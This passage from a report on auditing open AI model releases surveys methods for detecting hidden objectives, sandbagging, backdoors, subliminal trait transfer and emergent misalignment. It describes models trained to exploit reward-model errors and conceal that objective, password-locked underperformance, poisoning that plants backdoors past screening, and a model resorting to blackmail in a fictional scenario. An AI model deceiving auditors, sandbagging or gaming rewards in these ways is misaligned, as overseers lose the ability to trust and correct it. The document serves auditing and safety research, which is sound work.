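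Identifying the source of a text is harder without access to the model that wrote it. One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another compares the text with copies of the original model whose last phase of training used the same data in a different order. Ai2 had already published such copies of OLMo 2, and 640 tokens gave fairly strong evidence in a typical case. For most other models, someone would have to train the copies first.

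The simplest use of the test in auditing a full release is to check the published weights against the published data order. The researchers found the discrepancy in pythia-2.8b-deduped this way, and its match to the ordinary Pile had a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ of arising by chance. An auditor could also test a developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch. For example, if the model's probabilities follow the order of OLMo's training data, the model almost certainly derives from OLMo.

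A positive result links the weights to the published training run. It can't show that the published data was complete, because a developer could add unpublished documents without removing the trace of the original order.

### What logs and code reveal without a rerun

Training logs usually record the loss (the model's prediction error), the learning rate and the size of the weight adjustments at each step. An auditor can read them in an afternoon. A spike in the loss may point to bad data, and a gap or repeated steps in the log may indicate a restart. If the learning rate differs from the schedule in the code, someone probably changed it by hand.

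In the Open-1B run, the program skipped five updates whenever the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each change to the weights, became unusually large. This happened at steps 1,782 and 43,737. The ten skipped updates covered about 47 million tokens of the published data, which apparently never affected the weights.

Logs can also help an auditor find bugs. In an earlier attempt to train Open-1B, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues traced this to an error in the attention code that had stopped part of the model from learning. An auditor who sees a similar unexplained drift in a published log should look for the cause in the code.

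A loss curve can look normal despite serious mistakes in training. The Apertus team discarded their first attempt at the opening stage of Apertus 1.5 8B. They had set the learning rate too high. The training text was also missing its high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code, because the files were scattered across staff members' personal directories and the program that started the run found only some of them. The loss on text eventually recovered, but the test scores did not.

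The team also found that the combined loss, an average across text, images and audio, remained stable during the early decline in text prediction. An auditor should therefore look for separate figures for each type of data.

The code and settings describe what the developer planned, but the actual run may have differed. Near the end of the 70B model's cooldown, some of the datasets ran out, so the model was trained on a different mixture from the one the team intended. During the project, the supercomputer's automatic deletion of old files also removed part of the prepared text, which the team could recreate with their scripts. If they had published hashes of the files from before and after the deletion, an auditor could check whether the replacement was identical.

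Xu and colleagues deserve credit for describing these problems, but their list of released artifacts doesn't include the logs of the main training runs. Outsiders therefore largely have to rely on their account of what happened.

The developer writes the log, so it could be wrong or invented. An auditor can test it by loading a published checkpoint, running it with the same settings on the text that was supposed to come next, and comparing the loss with the figure in the log. This needs no training and very little computing power. If the figures differ by more than rounding error, the checkpoint, the data order or the log must be wrong. If they agree at many checkpoints, all three are probably genuine, though the developer could still have trained on extra documents between checkpoints.

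## Experiments on which kinds of access help auditors most

Auditing methods are hard to evaluate on real models because nobody knows in advance what flaws the models have. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model, give auditors different kinds of access, and see who finds it.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. They then asked four teams who knew nothing about its training to find out what was wrong with it.

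The objective involved reward models. A reward model imitates human judgements and scores a language model's replies during reinforcement learning. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, or penalizing advice to see a doctor. They trained Haiku in three ways:

1. They continued its pretraining on documents that described the 52 errors as real. Another language model wrote these in the style of paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs.
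2. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it exploit 47 of the errors, for instance by adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes.
3. During reinforcement learning, they also trained it to resist questions designed to make it reveal its objective.

The finished model also exploited the other five errors, although training had never rewarded it for doing so, and it exploited new errors described in its prompt. This is strong evidence that the model had learned a general objective, to do whatever it expects reward models to score highly, and not just 47 separate habits.

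Three teams got the model's weights and a sample of its training data, which contained 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 70,000 fine-tuning examples and about 10,000 reinforcement learning examples. Only about 450 of the pretraining sequences (0.01%) came from the invented documents. The fourth team could only send prompts through an interface. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them.

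| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Working hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Prefilled replies, then sparse autoencoder | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Interface only | Did not find the objective | More than 14 | More than 70 |

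A sparse autoencoder is an interpretability tool that breaks a model's activations down into "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the training text that activates it most. Team 1 succeeded because one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. After almost 200 features, the researcher reached one whose training text was about errors in reward models.

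Team 2 first listed the model's strange habits, such as ending a reply with an unrelated film recommendation. The team also made use of a mistake in the data, which had left tags for a hidden scratchpad in 44 of the fine-tuning examples. They wrote a scratchpad tag at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. This revealed more strange habits, and a prompt that listed them activated a feature about reward-model errors.

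Team 3 also used prefilling, starting replies as if the model were privately planning what not to mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the data for those terms, but first found one of the documents by searching for a fictional name from a reinforcement-learning example. This worked because the model that wrote the documents tended to reuse names. Marks and colleagues believe the planned search would also have succeeded immediately.

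Team 4 found less than 15% of the behaviours. The team noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but had too many possible explanations to test. For example, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each habit into the model directly, and the fine-tuning data would have helped it check. The task was still possible without the data, because the model would list all 52 errors if someone asked about the Oxford study by name.

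### How much the training data mattered

Team 3 had the weights but only prompted the model, so comparing it with Team 4 is the game's closest test of data access alone. Team 3 succeeded in 10 researcher-hours, while Team 4 failed after more than 70. But Team 4 came from outside Anthropic, and the teams differed in size and background, so data access may not explain the whole difference.

The data would have been much less useful without clues from the model. With one invented document in every 10,000 sequences, an auditor picking sequences at random would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one.

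After the game, Marks and colleagues checked whether a simpler method could have matched Team 1. They ran an embedding search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, with the same sentence as the query. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so an auditor with only the data could have made the same discovery.

Sparse autoencoders worked in some cases where the search failed. An auditor who searches for a recipe with misplaced chocolate mostly finds other recipes. But when the model writes a recipe with misplaced chocolate, some of its active features are about reward-model errors.

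The experiment's main weakness is that a small part of the training data explained the hidden objective outright. Marks and colleagues note that a real model's objectives may come from many sources, with no document that states them. Anthropic says in a shorter account of the game, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), that data access "proved crucial", but it advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

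Real training data is also far larger than the sample in the game. Spiesberger and colleagues' embedding search of Olmo 3's data covered only 1% of the pretraining text. An auditor of a full release might also have to search only a fraction of the data, and could miss a few hundred documents among billions.

Still, two later experiments support the value of data access. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when AI agents played the same game, interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that reading samples of training data could expose a planted loyalty when questioning the model revealed almost nothing, though their samples were small.

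### Planted behaviours in public models

Outsiders can't repeat the original game because the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku are private. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the model using Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and the same invented documents. They published the model and its training data.

The Llama version's objective is harder to uncover. When researchers had the original model complete a text about "the assistant" instead of answering as the assistant, 11.4% of samples revealed important information about reward-model errors. The rate for the Llama version was close to zero.

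Looking inside the model was more promising. One feature in a public sparse autoencoder became active at the words where the model exploited an error, such as when it added a country's population in brackets, and also responded to the invented documents. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they didn't run an auditing game to see whether anyone else would notice it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test built from the same Llama model. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. One method worked better than the other.

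An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it submitted up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with the helper | 53.2% |
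| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper mattered because it generated a wide range of prompts and ran them all. Without it, the agent often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never used it.

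Tools that read or altered the activations gave mixed results. When models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One reason was that some tools produced false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

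A tool could make a big difference in individual cases. The agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 runs, and either prefilling or text completion with the helper raised it to 15.

How a model had learned its behaviour also had a large effect. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which group the model resembled.

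AuditBench's most successful tools count as black-box because they use only the model's outputs, but they rely on prefilling or plain-text completion, which many commercial chat services don't allow. Anyone with the weights can use both, so the benchmark doesn't show that auditors can do without the weights. None of the tools searched the training data, so the benchmark can't confirm or contradict the main result of Anthropic's game.

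### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested how much they could learn about 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes by comparing each with its version from before fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the differences between their activations over the first few tokens.

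They then translated the average difference into words, and added an amplified copy of it to the later model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained on false claims about baking, this produced cooking terms and recipes.

An AI agent with these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models, after sending at most five prompts to both versions. Without these results, the best agent identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

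The method works mainly on narrow training. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made the agents fail. The method might therefore help with a short, specialized stage such as the charter training of Apertus 1.5 8B, but probably not with the model's main supervised fine-tuning.

A comparison can also fail because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, researchers gave auditors two similar models, only one of which had a hidden harmful behaviour. With language models, the auditors needed hints about the behaviour to find it.

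Auditors can miss problems even when they have the training data. The agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) had the fine-tuning data and access to each model before and after fine-tuning. It caught about half of the malicious fine-tuning jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones.

### Finding abilities that a model hides

When auditors test for a dangerous ability, a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model scores below its ability on tests. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two.

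In the first phase, the second team could prompt the models and examine their activations, but not train them. After up to 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and judged all three honest models to be sandbagging.

In the second phase, the team could also fine-tune the models, and it got two right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

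That confusion matters less in an audit of dangerous abilities, because the auditor mainly wants to know what the model can do after a little training. However, the auditor needs a correct answer to train on, which may require an expert. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for some other reason.

Fine-tuning may also help auditors find hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out these behaviours, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. Nobody has yet compared this method with other auditing methods.

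### Trading access for queries and computing power

The experiments above mostly compare tools or teams. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, instead varied three resources separately. The first was access, which ranged from the model's outputs alone to its hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation inside it. The second was "data", meaning the number of queries or recorded replies. The third was "compute", which they measured by the size of the probe, a small neural network that carried out the audit.

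The first task, on fairness, was to estimate how much a classifier's average prediction differed between two groups of people. With larger probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense, because the outputs already contain everything needed to calculate the difference.

Access can still reduce the number of queries such an audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes audits that continue until the evidence is strong enough. In one test, seeing the model's raw scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions reduced the average from 2,349 queries to 708.

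**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different query. Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The probe did no better than that when it saw only yes-or-no answers, however many queries it had. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the one nearest the input added a further 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little. Auditors can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by running the query on their own computers.

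The third task, lie detection, used recorded replies from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 replies scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 replies scored 0.98.

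These scores are for the kind of lies the probe was trained on. On other kinds, even probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. More access or more examples sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to the lies in its training set. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a probe that detects familiar lies well will also detect new kinds.

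Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to the training data or the weights, and left both to future work. Their study therefore can't show whether a developer should publish a dataset. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has the highest level of access that Goyal and colleagues tested, so that auditor's remaining limits are queries and computing power.

### Which artifacts answer which question

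The table lists the smallest set of artifacts that seems sufficient for each audit question. "Experiment" means researchers have used this kind of evidence successfully in a test or on a real release. "Reasoning" means the set follows from what the artifacts contain. No experiment has compared every possible set, so even the entries marked "Experiment" involve some judgement.

| Audit question | Smallest sufficient set | Basis |
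|---|---|---|
| Is a reported score correct? | Weights and the exact evaluation suite, including its settings | Experiment: repeated runs often come within a few points |
| Did the model train on the test questions? | The questions and the training data from every stage | Experiment: a search found copied logic questions in Olmo 3's data |
| At which stage did a behaviour appear? | A test and checkpoints from before and after each stage | Experiment: tests of Apertus 1.5 located the rise in refusals |
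| What in that stage caused it? | Those checkpoints, the stage's data and the training code | Reasoning: nobody has yet run the branches that would explain the Apertus refusals |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Prompting with prefilling, and searchable training data | Experiment: Marks and colleagues, but with a planted objective that the data explained |
| Who or what wrote the training data? | The data, a list of exact sources, and records of how people and programs produced it | Reasoning, supported by the Agaram team's audit of its own data |
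| Did the published data train these weights? | Weights and the data in training order | Experiment: the order test exposed the wrong dataset behind a Pythia model |
| Does the model have a dangerous ability? | Weights, a suitable test, and at least one correct answer for fine-tuning | Experiment: Taylor and colleagues, but with planted passwords |

The weights don't help an auditor find out who wrote the training data, and an auditor can search for test questions without them. Testing for dangerous abilities doesn't require the training data. A developer who publishes only the weights therefore lets outsiders test thoroughly what the model can do, but outsiders can't check most claims about where its abilities came from.

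The set for hidden objectives is the least certain. It was enough for Team 3, but one in 10,000 sequences in that team's data sample contained the answer. If no document explained the objective, an auditor would probably also need the weights and earlier checkpoints, and might still not find it.

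## Why the training record does not settle how a model will behave

Apertus 1.5 sometimes tells users that another company made it, particularly in languages with little training data. Apertus 1.0 did not do this. Xu and colleagues checked the post-training data carefully and found nothing in it that conveys another provider's identity. The fine-tuning conversations refer to Apertus, but the team included no examples written specifically to teach the model who made it.

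Xu and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the habit indirectly, from text other models had written. Some of that text is on the web pages used for pretraining, and some is in the reasoning traces the team took from openly released datasets. They call both "plausible carriers" but do not claim to have shown that either is responsible.

An auditor might search the fine-tuning data for a false identity, find none, and wrongly conclude that the model identifies itself correctly. The same problem applies to other behaviors. An expert can often work out what an ordinary program will do by reading it, but training code specifies only how to adjust the weights, and no known method predicts from the code and data how the finished model will behave.

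In the same release, preference training on text conversations alone also made the models about 17 points worse at marking where an object is in a picture. They still found the object but drew the box around it too loosely. Few auditors would look for the cause in text conversations.

Even researchers who design the training to produce a particular flaw have to test the model to find out what it learned. Marks and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, write that they can train specific behaviours but "lack control over how this training affects their learned objectives".

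An audit can reveal a fault in a model but can rarely rule out all faults. Even if Apertus names its maker correctly every time an auditor asks, it may give the wrong name in a language or type of question that the audit didn't cover.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Xu and colleagues base their explanation partly on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described it in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

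van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and extended it. Each student learned from 10,000 number sequences, and a control student learned from sequences by a teacher with no special preference. The effect was sometimes huge. A student whose teacher admired Donald Trump named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control.

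Inspecting the number sequences would not have helped an auditor much. A simple classifier trained to tell the sequences of a teacher model that loved pandas from ordinary ones scored an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

But the effect was inconsistent. When a teacher model's preferred animal was the elephant, dog or tiger, its student became less likely to name that animal. Transmission was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B.

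Part of the explanation may lie in how researchers run these experiments. To save computing power, most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, r is their rank, or width, and α controls the size of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

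In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank. With a wolf-loving teacher, the student's replies mentioned wolves 1% of the time at rank 1, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Without the system prompt used in training, the rate fell from 50% to 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

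Those results suggest that subliminal learning is a much smaller risk when developers train all of a model's weights. They don't settle the question, because the strongest original evidence came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models and no longer offers fine-tuning for the models in question, so outsiders can't check whether the same is true there.

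The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations:

v = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h stands for the activations, and the average is over many unrelated questions x. The result is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards the trait when added to its activations. Fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher wrote gave the student a very similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote those numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

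The vector partly predicts which preferences students will learn. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned the preferences that the vector could produce directly (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals, the vector had no effect and the preference did not transfer. An auditor could use this test on a suspected trait, but would need to know which trait to test and have access to the teacher. The auditor may also suspect a slightly different trait from the one the student learned most strongly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that preferences related to the teacher's often rose more than the teacher's own.

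### How Apertus might have learned the wrong name

Subliminal learning in this strict sense is unlikely to explain Apertus's behavior, because it works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, and the reasoning traces in the Apertus data came from other developers' models. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from Olmo 3 made Qwen's number sequences harder to predict.

Another experiment that Xu and colleagues cite fits better, because it worked between different model families. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Zhong (2026) collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several commercial models and removed any that mentioned an AI model or company. He fine-tuned open models on the remaining answers, then asked each model 22 questions about its identity, repeating each question eight times.

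The base version of Olmo 3 32B said it was Claude 2.8% of the time after training on human-written answers and 52.8% of the time after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. Training on answers from GPT-4o raised how often it said it was GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 had little effect.

Zhong's explanation is that the model already associates writing styles with names. Olmo 3's pretraining data contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT, along with many examples of how chatbots write. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers teaches the model to write like Claude, and it has already learned which name goes with that style. When Zhong had the answers rewritten in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost vanished in two of three models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, slightly less than half remained.

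Style is probably only part of the explanation. A follow-up, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, found that the similarity between a student's writing and an imitated model's did not predict whether the student claimed to be that model. Zhong also ran each experiment only once, and the instruction-tuned models gave much less consistent results than the base models.

If the explanation is right, two datasets combine to cause the behavior. The fine-tuning answers contain no names, and the web pages that mention ChatGPT are mostly accurate, so neither dataset would look wrong to an auditor reading it.

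A model that claims to be another model may not share its other traits. After Zhong trained a large Qwen model on Claude's answers, it claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time, but its answers about Taiwan and other sensitive Chinese topics stayed close to the Chinese government's position. If Apertus identifies itself as another company's model, an auditor therefore shouldn't assume that it also behaves like that model in other ways.

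The Apertus release is complete enough to test the team's explanation. An auditor could ask the same identity questions in several languages at each published checkpoint, starting with Apertus 1.0. If the false claims first appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning traces would be the most likely cause, and the auditor could repeat that stage with the traces rewritten in another style. The auditor could also use the method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), which identifies a model's teacher by comparing the model with its earlier base version. The Apertus team has published that version, but the comparison would miss any influence from the web pages because it can reveal only what the model learned afterward.

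### Narrow training with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On eight open questions about other topics, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

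In their controls, secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). So the same kind of flawed code could be harmful or harmless depending on the reason given for writing it. A data audit using a scanner that counts security flaws would get the same result for both insecure-code datasets.

Later studies found the effect harder to characterize. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on two harmless sets of preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and the researchers counted a reply as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

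| Training data | Coherent replies | Misaligned replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.88% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% |

An earlier study had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately harmful code. Either harmless data can do as much damage as harmful data, or the test counts replies that are merely strange. In the first case, an auditor cannot predict behaviour well from the training data, and in the second, the auditor cannot measure behaviour reliably.

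There is good evidence that measurements of misalignment have problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions, and that a loss of ability can look like a change in behaviour. Models with similar overall rates can also behave very differently, and a model with a low rate can still have changed greatly in one kind of behaviour.

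In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in length between those examples and the ones that had misaligned it. When the lengths were equal, the researchers could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly. Narrow training still caused misalignment in their experiments, so the phenomenon is real, but its strength depends on details, such as the length of replies, that few people would examine when reviewing a dataset for safety.

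### Poisoned data and data that passes screening

Someone may also add harmful data on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the result may not extend to more complex behaviours or much larger models. But an auditor who reads random samples has almost no chance of finding 250 documents among billions.

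Screening every document automatically is more practical, but it doesn't guarantee safety either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic which showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) reports that poisoned data with little effect on its own can produce a hidden backdoor in small models once clean data is added. An auditor who tests each dataset separately could therefore approve all of them and miss their combined effect.

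Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours cannot be detected efficiently.

### What reinforcement learning leaves out of the data

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the text that shapes the model exists before training starts, so a developer can publish it and an auditor can search it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of that text during the run. The published prompts may be thousands of arithmetic problems, but the model's habits come from its replies and the rewards given for them.

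A common method has the model try each prompt several times and gives every reply an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes all the tokens in a reply more likely if the reply's advantage, A, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model attempts a sum eight times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right reply has an advantage of +1 and each wrong reply has an advantage of −1.

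Suppose that three of the right replies and one of the wrong ones begin by restating the question. The advantages of those four replies add up to +2, so this update favours restating the question, although the reward program checks only the answer. Over many prompts, chance patterns like this tend to cancel out. If restating the question really goes with right answers, training strengthens the habit, and an auditor who has only the sums can't tell why.

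The rise in Apertus 1.5 70B's refusals during reinforcement learning, on prompts with no safety category, may be an example of this. To investigate, an auditor would need four kinds of record:

- the prompts
- the environments, meaning the programs and simulated tools the model works with
- the reward code and any judge models, with their exact versions
- the model's sampled replies and the reward for each one.

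Xu and colleagues released their version of the reinforcement-learning software. But they ran the reward environments as separate services on a different cluster, so the training program alone is not enough to recreate those environments. Their report's main list of released datasets does not include the sampled replies.

Rerunning the stage would not recover those replies, because the model generates words partly at random. The Apertus system is also asynchronous, meaning some machines keep generating replies while others update the weights. Small differences in timing can change which replies go into which update.

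Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. If the model had answered each of the roughly 349,300 prompts eight times, at 2,000 tokens per reply and four bytes per token, the text would take about 22 GB, far less than a single checkpoint of the 70B model.

An auditor who had the model's replies could look for wrong answers that earned a reward, or for habits that became more common during training. The records would still not show how far the model generalizes. Marks and colleagues' model, for example, exploited five errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

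### Retraining with and without the suspect data

With a full release, outsiders can investigate causes that they can't find by reading, because they can retrain the model without the suspect data.

The clearest example is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using the same recipe but filtering out different amounts of text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that subject and about as well on unrelated tests. They were also hard to teach the subject afterwards, with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

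The team released the models, so other researchers can test how the filtering affects behaviours the team never considered. The result also shows that a data audit can sometimes help predict how a model will behave. A model is unlikely to recite specialized facts that were missing from its training data, though a very capable one might work some of them out. Habits and preferences are harder to rule out this way, because a model can learn them from text that doesn't display them.

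In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy ran cheaper experiments of this kind on habits. In one, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which almost always resorted to blackmail in a fictional office scenario, and the student was a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron, trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. In another, the teacher was a Qwen model that often denied documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the student was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

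| Student's training data | Blackmail by Nemotron | Facts denied by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None from the teacher | 4.7% | About 1% |
| All the teacher's answers | 25.8% | More than 30% |
| Suspect examples deleted | 26.2% | About 35% |
| Suspect examples answered by another model | 8.7% | — |
| 660 honest answers about China added | — | About 5% |

The suspect examples were 844 role-play prompts in the blackmail experiment and anything related to China in the other experiment, where the filter found only four. Deleting them made no difference in either experiment, so the students must have been able to learn the habits from the remaining answers. Replacing the role-play answers, or adding honest ones about China, worked much better. Because the new answers teach the opposite behaviour, this result shows how to correct the habit but not where it came from. An auditor looking for the cause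 should give more weight to the deletion test.

*Imprinting* (2026) has a good design for comparing teachers. It used only science and mathematics questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. Because the questions are identical and the answers are all correct, any consistent difference between the students must come from how the teachers wrote.

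Such tests require the auditor to suspect something, and the number of possibilities to test grows quickly. If a stage uses 20 datasets, removing each one in turn takes 20 runs. If two datasets matter only in combination, as Clarke and colleagues' results suggest can happen, there are 190 pairs to test. For the preference stage of Apertus 1.5 8B, testing every pair could take nearly as much computing power as the model's whole continued pretraining.

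Auditors will therefore usually experiment on smaller models, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. Zhong found that Olmo 3 32B picked up a teacher's identity more readily than its smaller counterpart. During reinforcement learning, refusals rose much more in the 70B Apertus model than in the 8B. Conmy tried to pass blackmailing behavior on to Llama 3.2 3B and failed, apparently because the model was too small to follow the scenario. A fault in a small model is good evidence that the data can cause it, but good behavior in a small model is weak evidence of how a larger model trained on the same data will behave.

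Shrinking the dataset can also mislead an auditor. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, an auditor who cuts a corpus to a twentieth of its size might keep only 12 of 250 poisoned documents and see no effect.

Using LoRA to save money adds another risk. Subliminal learning in open models seems to depend on LoRA, so a cheap rerun could produce a trait that the developer's full training never did. Where possible, an auditor should train all the weights, as the developer did. But even a group that can afford to repeat a stage of Apertus's post-training could not test the influence of the web pages in the same way, because it would have to repeat the pretraining without them.

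## What lies outside the released pipeline

Even if an auditor repeated all of Apertus's training, the result would only be a model. Most people use a model through a service that someone has built around it, and whoever runs the service makes further choices that affect the replies:

- the system prompt, which can set a tone or forbid a subject
- tools, such as web search or a program that runs code
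- filters that block some requests or replies
- compression
- generation settings, including when a reply should stop.

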